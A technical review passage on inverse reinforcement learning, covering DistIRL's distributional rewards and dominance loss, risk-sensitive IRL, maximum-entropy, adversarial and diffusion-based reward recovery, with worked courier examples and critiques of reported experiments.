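A tip that is equally likely to be one or five euros dominates a tip that is equally likely to be zero or four, because it is at least as likely to exceed any given amount. Neither the steady customer's tip nor the erratic customer's dominates the other, because the steady customer always gives something but never as much as four euros.

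Hadar and Russell proved in 1969 that $X$ dominates $Y$ exactly when $X$ has at least as high an expected utility as $Y$ under every non-decreasing utility function. A cautious courier and a gambler would therefore both accept the dominating tip in place of the other.

The new loss measures how far the expert's return $Z^E$ is from dominating the learner's return $Z^\pi$:

$$L(\pi, r) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big[F_{Z^E}(z) - F_{Z^\pi}(z)\big]_+ dz = \int_0^1 \big[F^{-1}_{Z^\pi}(v) - F^{-1}_{Z^E}(v)\big]_+ dv.$$

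Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the quantile $F^{-1}(v)$ is the value that a share $v$ of the outcomes don't exceed. Suppose the expert serves the steady customer and the learner serves the erratic one. The expert's quantiles are all 2, while the learner's are 0 in the lower half and 4 in the upper half. The learner's quantiles exceed the expert's by 2 in the upper half, so the loss is 1, even though the difference in means is 0.

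The quantile form is easy to estimate. The algorithm samples returns for the expert and the learner, sorts each set, subtracts the expert's values from the learner's rank by rank, and averages the positive differences. DistIRL works offline, without a simulator, so it can't run the learner's policy to collect new trajectories. Instead, it samples an action from the current policy at each state in the expert's recordings, then samples a reward for that action.

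### The reward step

To turn the loss into a rule for learning rewards, Wu and colleagues use an energy-based model, which gives a high probability to whatever has a low score:

$$p(D \mid r) \propto e^{-L(\pi, r)}.$$

They combine this with a prior $p_0$, usually a standard normal distribution, and train a reward network $q$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(\pi,r)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

This is the negative of an evidence lower bound like the one AVRIL starts from, so Wu and colleagues call $q$ an approximate posterior. But DistIRL draws a new reward from $q$ at every step, instead of one reward function for the whole run, so the spread of $q$ acts as variation in the reward itself. The loss also doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, whereas the log-likelihood in an ordinary posterior does. The prior therefore has as much influence after a thousand runs as after ten, although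 an estimate of the variation in Ana's tips should depend less on the prior as evidence accumulates.

The simplest reward network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each state and action. The skew-normal version adds a parameter that lengthens one tail. A third version outputs quantiles directly and can represent many more distribution shapes. With a normal reward model and a standard normal prior, the KL term grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, so the method attributes some randomness to every reward, even when the true rewards are deterministic.

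All three versions treat the rewards of different states and actions as independent, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. For example, if rain makes every customer more generous on the same day, Ana's daily income varies more than the model predicts.

### The critic and the cautious policy

The policy step needs the distribution of future returns for each action. DistIRL gets it from distributional reinforcement learning, which replaces the Bellman equation for averages with one for random variables:

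$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r(s,a) + \gamma Z(s',a').$$

The symbol means that the two sides have the same distribution. A network called the critic represents that distribution with 200 quantiles. It learns each quantile by comparing its estimate with sampled outcomes and weighting errors unequally. For the 5% quantile, an outcome below the estimate counts 19 times as much as one equally far above it, so the estimate settles where about 5% of the outcomes lie below it.

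Earlier work used such critics without making rewards random. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, trained a quantile critic but inferred a single fixed reward and chose actions by the mean of the return distribution. With three demonstrations, RIZE reached expert-level performance on a simulated humanoid robot, while the three comparison methods did not. However, the comparison plotted only the best quarter of episode returns, and RIZE interacts with the environment during training, which DistIRL can't do.

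DistIRL chooses actions by a distortion risk measure, a weighted average of the quantiles:

$$M(X) = \int_0^1 F_X^{-1}(v)\, dw(v),$$

where $w$ rises from 0 to 1. If $w(v) = v$, all quantiles count equally and $M$ is the mean. CVaR at level $\alpha$ uses $w(v) = \min(v/\alpha, 1)$, which counts only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For the erratic customer, CVaR at 5% is 0, and at 80% it is $(0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 4)/0.8 = 1.5$. The steady customer scores 2 at every level. Wang's transform, another member of the family, has a parameter that runs from risk-seeking through neutral to risk-averse.

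Ideally, the policy step would raise the learner's returns exactly where they exceed the expert's, but that set of quantiles depends on distributions that are still changing. Wu and colleagues use a fixed risk measure instead, by default CVaR at 5%. With 200 quantiles, this is the average of the lowest ten. The policy then takes actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with $M$. Wu and colleagues also prove that if one return scores at least as high as another on every distortion risk measure, it dominates the other. A single measure gives a much weaker guarantee, since CVaR at 5% ignores the better 95% of outcomes.

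DistIRL's policy also fails to match many cautious experts because it depends only on the current state, unless someone adds past earnings to that state. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect that most people would take the gamble more readily if they already had €1,000. The best action then depends on what the person has earned so far, as well as on the current state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2026) reports that policies that take past earnings into account have advantages when the goal is to reproduce an expert's return distribution.

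### The convergence theorem

The algorithm alternates between updating the critic, the policy and the reward. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the critic and policy keep up with the changing reward and the average squared gradient of the reward objective goes to zero. With the best step size, this average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations, so reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations.

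The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, which the implementation ensures by squashing them into a fixed range. It also assumes that small changes to the network change the reward distribution only slightly, that the risk measure is well behaved, and that errors in the gradient shrink with errors in the critic. These assumptions are fairly ordinary, but the proof also assumes that the reward objective is smooth, which is harder to justify because the positive part in the loss has a kink where two different policies have the same return distribution. In addition, the proof applies the risk measure at every step, whereas the training objective applies it once to the whole return. Applying CVaR at 5% twice can concentrate on the worst 5% of the worst 5%, which is far more pessimistic than applying it once.

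Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes to the reward network no longer improve the objective. The reward distribution learned there may differ from the expert's and may not be useful.

### A reward that explains every demonstration

Suppose the reward network returns the prior for every state and action, so that every customer's tip has the same standard normal distribution. The learner's sampled runs are as long as the expert's because they use the same recorded states, so the two return distributions are identical. The loss and the KL term are then both 0. Neither can be negative, so this is the best possible score, and the reward network can achieve it for any demonstrations.

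The policy step doesn't help, because if all actions have the same return distribution, the risk measure can't separate them and the entropy bonus makes the policy uniformly random. The reward step again can't lower the loss. Since the lowest loss is 0 for every policy, the uniformly random policy solves the game as written.

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Suppose the expert always serves the steady customer, and the learner serves each customer half the time. Raising the steady customer's reward by 1 lowers the difference in means (learner minus expert) from 0 to $-0.5$, which improves the reward step's objective. In DistIRL, the positive part turns every negative difference into 0, so making the expert strictly better than the learner doesn't improve the objective.

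The likelihood should favour an informative reward over one that is the same everywhere. An energy-based model has to divide $e^{-L}$ by its sum over all the demonstrations that the expert might have produced. Suppose there are only two possible demonstrations. An informative reward might give the real one a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so the real one has probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. A reward that is the same everywhere gives both a loss of 0, so each has probability 0.5. The divisor therefore favours the informative reward. It depends on the reward, but Wu and colleagues drop it on the ground that it doesn't. Dropping it in the example of Ana's fork in the park would have made her choice irrelevant.

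The theorems and appendices don't rule out this empty solution. Wu and colleagues state that DistIRL doesn't recover a unique true reward, only one compatible with the demonstrations under the chosen prior, reward model and loss. Their trained policies often come close to the expert's performance, so training evidently doesn't end at the empty solution. One possible reason is sampling noise. Two finite samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the estimated loss stays above 0 until the expert's returns are somewhat better than the learner's. The prior's weight may matter too, since the published settings list a reward regularisation of only 0.01. If these explanations are right, the learned rewards depend partly on the sample size and other training settings, and it would be worth measuring how much.

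### Spread and attitude to risk

A second difficulty is that a risk-neutral courier's choices don't depend on how much her tips vary. Even with a corrected likelihood, any spread that a learner estimates for them comes from its prior and its other assumptions.

A cautious courier reveals more, but only in combination with her degree of caution. For a normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

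$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \mu - \kappa\sigma,$$

where $\kappa$ is 2.06 at the 5% level, 0.80 at the 50% level and 0 for a risk-neutral courier. Suppose a tip has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and Ana maximises CVaR at 5%. The tip is worth $1 - 2.06 = -1.06$ to her. If it is the only reward of the trip, she behaves exactly as she would towards a customer who always costs her 1.06.

A learner that sees Ana choose among rounds of different lengths could in principle solve for both the mean and the standard deviation of a tip. The total of four independent tips has a mean of $4\mu$ but a standard deviation of only $2\sigma$, so she minds the risk less per customer on a round of four than on a single visit.

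The learner still couldn't infer how cautious she is. If all the randomness comes from independent normal rewards, her choices depend on $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ only through their product, so doubling every standard deviation and halving $\kappa$ leaves her choices unchanged. If she really uses the 50% level and the true standard deviation is 2, a learner that assumes the 5% level will infer a standard deviation of about 0.8. More demonstrations won't correct this. It would help to see her choose whether to take a gamble whose odds and stakes the learner already knows, because her choice would then be evidence of how cautious she is.

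Research on risk-sensitive IRL has mostly held rewards fixed and inferred the attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli model that attitude as a utility function $U$ of the total reward, which is linear for a risk-neutral expert and concave for a cautious one. They distinguish three problems: learning the utility when the reward is known, learning the reward when the utility is known, and learning both. They solve the first and call the last the most interesting and challenging. Even when the reward is known, many utilities fit the same behaviour, and some of them make wrong predictions if the transition probabilities or rewards change. If nothing in the environment is random, the utility has no effect on behaviour. Demonstrations from several environments reduce the number of utilities that fit.

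The learner can also choose those environments. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) considers an agent with an unknown cost function and an unknown risk measure from a family that includes CVaR. If the true pair is on a finite list of candidates, then under some technical conditions any two distinct candidates would lead the agent to act differently in some environment. Randomly designed questions therefore identify the true pair in the long run, and in simulations, questions that the learner selected carefully identified it much faster. The courier company could question Ana this way by offering her a few bets with known odds before reading her logs.

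In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh and colleagues used passive data on people's driving in a simulator to infer both a risk measure and a cost function. Their model predicted the driving significantly better than a risk-neutral one. But a model can predict well without separating the risk measure from the cost function correctly, because a change in one can offset a change in the other, as with $\kappa$ and $\sigma$. DistIRL infers random rewards, which none of these three projects does, but it fixes the attitude to risk in advance. Wu and colleagues leave learning that attitude to future work.

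### A gridworld with a risky goal

Wu and colleagues' simplest experiment shows how much that choice matters. An agent starts at the middle of the left edge of a five-by-five grid and can walk to a goal in either right-hand corner, each six moves away. The top goal's reward is random, with mean 1 and variance 1, while the bottom goal's reward is reliable. They trained a risk-averse agent and recorded ten runs, nine of which ended at the bottom goal.

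From these runs, DistIRL found both goals and assigned a high variance to the top one. The Bayesian baseline recovered the means reasonably well but missed the variance. It also assigned false high values to the lower left corner. Wu and colleagues conclude that a learner has to compare whole distributions to find the variance.

The ten runs alone can't establish that the top goal's reward is variable, because a low but certain reward there would explain the agent's preference for the bottom goal just as well. DistIRL's result also depends on its assumption that the agent is risk-averse, which was true here by construction. A better test would repeat the experiment with an agent that avoids the top goal because the average reward there is lower, and check that DistIRL doesn't infer a high variance in that case too.

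The dominance criterion can give the true rewards a higher loss than wrong ones. If the expert goes to the bottom goal, which always gives 1, and the learner goes to the top goal, the true rewards have a loss of about 0.4, because the top goal gives more than 1 half the time. Wrongly inferring that the top goal is equally reliable would bring the loss to 0. A cautious expert often turns down options that are not dominated, whereas the reward step favours rewards under which even a risk-seeking agent would make the expert's choice.

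Comparing the spread of a Bayesian posterior with the true variance isn't a fair test either. Suppose the company could see the erratic customer's tips directly. The tips have a standard deviation of 2, but the uncertainty about their average is $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ after 100 tips and 0.02 after 10,000. A correct posterior over a fixed reward function should therefore miss the variance.

Wu and colleagues' appendix separates methods that have a posterior over reward parameters from those that recover a distribution of rewards. But their summary for general readers on the conference website blurs this distinction by giving rare robot failures and varying brain signals as examples of a score that is "uncertain". A fair comparison would be with a method that also models random rewards and risk aversion but matches only means, and the ablations described below include something close to that.

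### Mice and dopamine

One unusual test compares inferred rewards with a brain signal. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023), mice explored an empty arena in the dark while a fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in assembling movements into sequences. Software divided their behaviour into 37 common "syllables", such as rearing or grooming, which typically lasted less than half a second.

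When a syllable coincided with a large burst of dopamine, the mouse used it more over the next few minutes. To test whether dopamine caused this, the researchers triggered its release with light whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. The mice used that syllable more, although only some of them learned the association. The researchers also trained a simulated agent with dopamine as its reward, and its transitions between syllables came to resemble those of the mice. A later review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, cites the study as strong support for dopamine's role as a moment-to-moment teaching signal.

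Wu and colleagues inferred rewards from 159 sequences built from ten syllables, treating the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. They used the dopamine recordings only afterwards, to compare with the inferred rewards. The mean inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with mean dopamine, and DistIRL with skew-normal rewards did better than fixed rewards or the Bayesian baseline. Its reward distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine distributions, which are often skewed to the right.

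A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variance, which is interesting for a signal that the learner never saw. The comparison of means supports the idea that the mice act as if dopamine were rewarding. The comparison of shapes is harder to interpret because the distance between two distributions depends on the scale and zero point of the reward, which behaviour doesn't fix. If the dopamine signal had been standardised, a learner that returned its standard normal prior for every transition would already match much of it. Including that learner as a baseline would show how much the behaviour contributed.

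It is also unclear whether dopamine is the right target. Markowitz and colleagues treat it as a reward in their model but warn that their data also fit a prediction error, the difference between a reward and what the animal expected. The spread of prediction errors would reflect changing expectations as well as changing rewards. In Markowitz and colleagues' model, a burst of dopamine also makes the next few choices more random, an effect that DistIRL's model of the expert leaves out. The mice changed their habits within minutes, while IRL assumes a fixed policy.

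### Robots with rare, costly failures

The control experiments have known rewards and use three simulated robots: a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. At each step that the half-cheetah exceeds a speed limit, it loses 70 points with probability 0.1. The hopper and walker risk losing 50 and 30 points, respectively, if they lean too far. Wu and colleagues trained experts to maximise CVaR on these tasks and gave each learner ten demonstrations. In a second experiment, on standard tasks without random penalties, the demonstrations came from a public dataset.

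The table gives average returns. ValueDICE is an offline imitation method that matches the states and actions the expert visits, and Offline ML-IRL infers a fixed reward using a learned model of the environment.

| Method | Half-cheetah, penalties | Hopper, penalties | Walker, penalties | Half-cheetah, standard | Hopper, standard | Walker, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3469 | 886 | 1526 | 7779 | 3411 | 4570 |
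| Behavioural cloning | 2828 | 346 | 1321 | 623 | 3236 | 2822 |
| ValueDICE | 1259 | 260 | 798 | 4935 | 3073 | 3191 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 | 11231 | 3347 | 4201 |
| Expert | 3540 | 892 | 1478 | 12175 | 3512 | 5384 |

With random penalties, DistIRL performs close to the expert on all three robots and far ahead of behavioural cloning on the hopper. It needs few demonstrations, and with only one it still scored 3238 on the half-cheetah and 749 on the hopper. Offline ML-IRL did badly, but its model of the environment came from risk-neutral behaviour and didn't suit these experts, so its scores are weak evidence about fixed-reward methods in general.

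On the standard half-cheetah task, Offline ML-IRL scores far higher than DistIRL, but it used additional data. Wu and colleagues report that DistIRL reaches 11239 when given the same amount. Modelling rewards as random therefore doesn't seem to hurt performance much when the rewards are deterministic.

These scores show that the policies are good, but not that the inferred reward distributions are right. Wu and colleagues also compared return distributions on the half-cheetah, where DistIRL's matched the expert's much more closely than the Bayesian baseline's did, including in skewness and tails. This is a coarse test of the reward distributions, though, because adding up many rewards hides their individual shapes. A 10% chance of losing 70 points is very skewed, but the sum of 100 such independent penalties has only a tenth of the skewness. A symmetrical reward model can match that sum quite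 well while missing the rare failure, which is what an engineer would most want to know about.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wu and colleagues switched off parts of DistIRL to measure their separate effects, using a half-cheetah task with right-skewed random rewards and a risk-averse expert. They scaled the scores so that the worst variant gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Reward model | Critic | Reward loss | Score |
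|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Quantiles | Dominance | 1.00 |
| Random | Mean only | Dominance | 0.67 |
| Random | Mean only | Means | 0.33 |
| Random | Quantiles | Means | 0.22 |
| Fixed | Mean only | Means | 0.22 |
| Fixed | Quantiles | Means | 0.00 |

The dominance loss makes the largest difference, raising the score from 0.22 to 1.00 when used with a quantile critic. The method in the fourth row is the fair baseline that the gridworld experiment lacked, since it has random rewards and a critic that can represent risk, and it does poorly. This result is better evidence for comparing whole distributions than the comparison with Bayesian posteriors. The quantile critic helps only when combined with the dominance loss, and the score of 0.67 without the quantile critic varied a lot between runs.

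Wu and colleagues equate the last row with RIZE and the third row with Bayesian IRL, but neither match is close enough to rank the original methods. The last row leaves out RIZE's interaction with the environment, and the third row has no Boltzmann likelihood and no posterior that narrows with data.

A final ablation varied the assumed attitude to risk on the half-cheetah with penalties. With CVaR, the score was 3540 at 5%, 3384 at 50% and 2851 at 90%, which is nearly risk-neutral. The main table gives 3469 for CVaR at 5% and 3540 for the expert, so one of the figures may be misplaced, but the difference is small. With Wang's transform, the score was 3439 when strongly risk-averse, 2670 when almost neutral and 445 when strongly risk-seeking.

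Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the exact risk measure matters little as long as it is roughly right. This holds for CVaR between 5% and 50%, but the almost neutral version of Wang's transform did slightly worse than behavioural cloning, which infers no reward. The ablation also measured only returns. Between the 5% and 50% levels, the policy's score fell by about 4%, while the calculation for normal rewards above implies that the inferred standard deviation could change by a factor of 2.6.

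## Generative models of behaviour and the single reward inside them

DistIRL builds on maximum-entropy IRL, which also underlies many methods that learn generative models of the expert's behaviour. The methods below each extract only one reward function from such a model.

### Maximum-entropy IRL and its normalising constant

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. It gives a probability to each trajectory $\tau$, a complete route with all its states and actions. In a town without randomness, and with $\beta = 1$,

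$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{G(\tau')},$$

where $G$ is the return and the normalising constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If Ana can choose among three routes with returns of 2, 1 and 0, then $Z = 7.4 + 2.7 + 1 = 11.1$, and she takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This is an energy-based model like the one in DistIRL, with the negative return as the energy.

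The learner adjusts the reward function to make the demonstrations more probable. If $\theta$ stands for the settings of the reward function, the direction of improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta G(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\nabla_\theta G(\tau)\big].$$

Each update raises the reward of what Ana did and lowers the reward of what the current model predicts she will do. The second term comes from $Z$ and is harder to compute, because 20 junctions with three options each give about 3.5 billion possible routes. The first applications computed $Z$ exactly with dynamic programming, which works only in small environments with known transition probabilities.

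Guided cost learning (2016) instead estimates $Z$ from samples. A second model $q$ generates routes, and the learner averages $e^{G(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ over them. This average is correct in the long run but can be badly wrong for a finite sample. Suppose $q$ generates Ana's best route 1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly between the other two. A sample of fifty routes has a 60% chance of missing the best one, and when it does, the estimate of $Z$ is about 3.8 instead of 11.1. Guided cost learning therefore keeps retraining $q$ to generate routes with high returns, and adds the demonstrations to the sample so that it always includes some good routes. The ideal $q$ is $p$, so $q$ gradually becomes an apprentice policy.

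### The link to adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. The generator produces examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. If real examples have density $p$ and generated ones have density $q$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$.

An ordinary discriminator has to learn this ratio from scratch. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) pointed out that in IRL the learner already knows $q$, because the generator is its own policy. The discriminator therefore only has to learn $p$, which can take the maximum-entropy form:

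$$D(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{G(\tau)}}{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{G(\tau)} + q(\tau)}.$$

If the reward model gives a route a probability of 0.6 and the generator gives it 0.2, the discriminator assigns a 75% probability that the route is Ana's. Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator yields the same estimate of $Z$ and the same reward updates as guided cost learning. The generator maximises return plus an entropy bonus, as the policy does in maximum-entropy IRL.

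Their paper was theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks, because judging whole trajectories gave the generator a poor learning signal.

### GAIL keeps the policy and discards the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), asked why someone who only wants a policy should first infer a reward function. They worked with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. They proved that if a learner runs maximum-entropy IRL with no penalty on the reward function, then finds the best policy for the inferred reward, that policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward function serves only as a set of Lagrange multipliers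 that push the policy towards this match.

GAIL pursues the match directly. Its discriminator can be any function of state and action, and it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))],$$

where $E$ is the expert, while the policy tries to fool it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the overall goal as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the two occupancy measures, minus an entropy term.

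Once the policy matches Ana's, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two policies and outputs 0.5 everywhere. It would also output 0.5 everywhere for a courier with the opposite tastes, so the finished discriminator contains no information about what Ana wants. GAIL discards it and keeps the policy.

### AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues put the policy's density back into the discriminator, this time for single steps:

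$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The finished discriminator still outputs 0.5, but that now requires $e^f = \pi(a \mid s)$, so the learned function is $f = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This is the reward function that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for $v = 0$, which restates Ana's habits as preferences and fails once the city closes the bridge. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) therefore splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

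$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant under three conditions. The environment must be deterministic, the true reward must depend on the state alone, and all states must be linked, directly or through a chain of links. Two places are directly linked if some third place leads to both in one step. If $g$ still contained some shaping, all places one step from the same junction would need the same potential, because $g$ cannot depend on where Ana goes next. Since chains of links connect the whole town, the potential must then be the same everywhere. In the town where every move crosses the river, no place leads to both banks in one step, so the proof fails.

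AIRL thus removes the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. If a courier hates left turns, her reward also depends on her actions, but the learner could not detect this from her logs.

The assumption helps a great deal where it holds. In randomly generated problems with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped version, which led to behaviour hardly better than random after the transition probabilities changed. In another test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with $-59$ for the policy copied by GAIL and 316 for an agent trained on the true reward.

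When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, but the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's score on the half-cheetah from 1,840 to 892.

### A soft Q-function inside a diffusion policy

Adversarial methods have to keep updating a policy while the reward changes, which makes them slow and often unstable. Diffusion policies can avoid this problem. To train one, researchers add random noise to the expert's recorded actions and teach a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise, step by step, into an action the expert might take.

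To remove noise, the network has to know which small change would make an action more typical of the expert. That direction is the score, $\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, use the fact that a maximum-causal-entropy expert's score is also the slope of its soft Q-function. Such an expert's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha} - \log Z(s),$$

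where $\alpha$ is $1/\beta$. The constant $Z(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, so it disappears when we take the slope with respect to $a$:

$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) = \alpha\, \nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The normalising constant that made maximum-entropy IRL hard never has to be computed.

Suppose Ana's speed on a certain street is normally distributed around 18 km/h with a standard deviation of 2, and $\alpha = 1$. The score at speed $a$ is $-(a-18)/4$. Integrating the score from 18 to 22 km/h gives $-2$, so riding at 22 has a Q-value 2 lower than riding at 18.

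An ordinary diffusion network outputs the slopes directly, and they may be inconsistent. Adding them up around a closed loop might not give zero, which would imply that she prefers action A to B, B to C and C to A. Ji and colleagues' method, EnergyFlow, avoids this by having the network output a single number, the energy $E(a,s)$, and using its negative slope as the score. Integrating gives

$$Q(s,a) = -\alpha E(a,s) + c(s),$$

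with an unknown constant $c(s)$ for each state.

### What the energy leaves undetermined

Because of the constant, EnergyFlow can rank actions within a state but can't compare states. For example, if Ana rides at 12 km/h on a cobbled street, her speeds there show how much she would mind going faster, but not whether she likes cobbles.

The scale $\alpha$ is also unknown. The energy describes a Q-value, which includes future rewards, so extracting the immediate reward requires the value of the next state. Comparisons between very different actions are also sensitive to errors in the learned score. Ji and colleagues prove that if the score is off by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the energy difference between two actions is off by at most $\eta$ times the distance between them. If Ana either rides at 18 km/h or pushes her bicycle at 4 km/h, comparing the two means adding up slopes across speeds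 she almost never uses, where the network has few examples to learn from.

Using the raw energy as a reward can therefore mislead an agent. If the arbitrary constant made every action at the kiosk look 5 points better, an agent that adds up rewards would wait at the kiosk to collect them. Ji and colleagues note that such a constant is generally not potential shaping and can change the optimal policy. Their remedy, centring, compares each action with the average of 16 random actions in the same state:

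$$\tilde r(s,a) = -E(a,s) + \tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} E(a_i,s).$$

This cancels $c(s)$ but doesn't recover the true comparison between states. The centred reward is highest where a good action is much better than a random one, so it attracts an agent to places that require precision, such as a narrow bridge, whether or not Ana likes them.

### How well EnergyFlow works

Ji and colleagues tested EnergyFlow on ten simulated robot tasks, five from each of two benchmarks. The table gives average success rates. Flow Policy is another generative model of actions, and NEAR learns an energy-based reward and then trains a policy on it.

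| Method | RoboMimic | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyFlow | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Diffusion Policy | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| Flow Policy | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| IQ-Learn | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| NEAR | 66.5% | 63.6% |

EnergyFlow made its largest gain over Diffusion Policy on RoboMimic's hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, where it raised the success rate from 77.2% to 84.2%. It also performed better when the objects started in unfamiliar positions, and it succeeded in every trial of two tasks on a real robot.

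To test the reward itself, rather than the actions the network generates, Ji and colleagues trained new agents on it for 200,000 steps in two of the RoboMimic tasks. Learning stalled early with the raw energy, but agents trained on the centred reward performed nearly as well as those trained on a detailed hand-made reward. Adding a bonus for finishing the task worked best. Centring may suit such tasks because the moments that need precision, such as fitting a nut onto a peg, are also the ones that matter.

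In the nut-and-peg task, agents trained on the centred reward succeeded 95.3% of the time, the same rate as EnergyFlow's generated actions. The reward therefore preserved the expert's skill, but copying the expert worked just as well without a reward. A harder test would change the robot's body or surroundings after learning the reward, as Fu and colleagues did with the ant. Ji and colleagues didn't do this, and they didn't compare the learned reward with the true one.

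### Choosing the missing constant

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. Their method, LFIRL, starts from the same link between score and soft Q-function, and then estimates the missing constant in three stages:

1. Train a Q-network whose slopes match the diffusion policy's score, and estimate the soft value of each state from it.
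2. Choose an offset for each state that keeps the implied rewards, $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, as small as possible in squared size. States that end the task must have a value of zero.
3. Recompute the values with these offsets and train a reward network on the implied rewards.

Each stage runs once, so LFIRL took about a third to a half as long as the fastest competing method on most tasks. Over six tasks, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Leaving out the offsets worsened the results on the tasks tested.

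The zero value at the end of a task is real information, like the known final value in the deadline results described earlier, but the preference for small rewards is a convention. On the trip past the kiosk, Ana's true rewards are 1 and then 0. Even if the learner knows the trip has a return of 1, the smallest rewards that fit are 0.55 and 0.50, since $0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.50 = 1$. LFIRL's rule would therefore spread her liking for the first stretch over both stretches. Correlations of 0.77 suggest that the rule suits these benchmarks fairly well, but the courier company can't tell from them whether it suits Ana.

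Other methods combine generative models and rewards differently. *IL-flOw* (2022) fits a density model to the expert's movements from state to state and uses the log density as the reward, so an agent gets a higher reward for moving as the expert typically does. *FM-IRL* (2025) uses a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, to supply the reward for a simpler policy. Oliveira's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Generative Planning Models in Trajectory Space* learns a reward that steers a general trajectory generator towards the demonstrated behaviour. This worked well in simple environments but lagged behind in complex ones.

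### Varied behaviour and uncertain rewards

Variety in generated behaviour is different from uncertainty about rewards, because collecting more data should reduce only the uncertainty. Suppose Ana passes a lamp post on the left half the time and on the right half the time. After 10,000 more trips, the generated routes should be just as varied as before, but the company's uncertainty about whether she prefers one side should almost vanish.

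Generated behaviour can have no spread even when the reward is uncertain. If an optimal courier always takes the canal path, every generated route is the same, but the company still can't tell how much she minds the main road. The spread can also be large when the reward is well known, so it isn't a reliable measure of uncertainty about the reward.

A designer can deliberately link varied behaviour to uncertainty about the reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a distribution over reward functions and trains a policy whose variety reflects it. Varied actions indicate reward uncertainty in this case only because the distribution was an input. An observer could not tell from the actions alone whether they came from this process or from one with a single reward.

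### Ensembles of point estimates

An easy way to get several reward functions is to train the same method several times from different random starting points. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) applied a variant of AIRL to the choices of 52 people. Across three runs, the share of choices that the model predicted correctly differed by at most 0.005. But the reward functions from two of the runs had a correlation of only 0.80, so more than a third of the variance in one was not linearly predictable from the other. Changing the starting point altered the inferred reward nearly as much as switching to a different version of AIRL, whose rewards had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.78 with those of the original variant.

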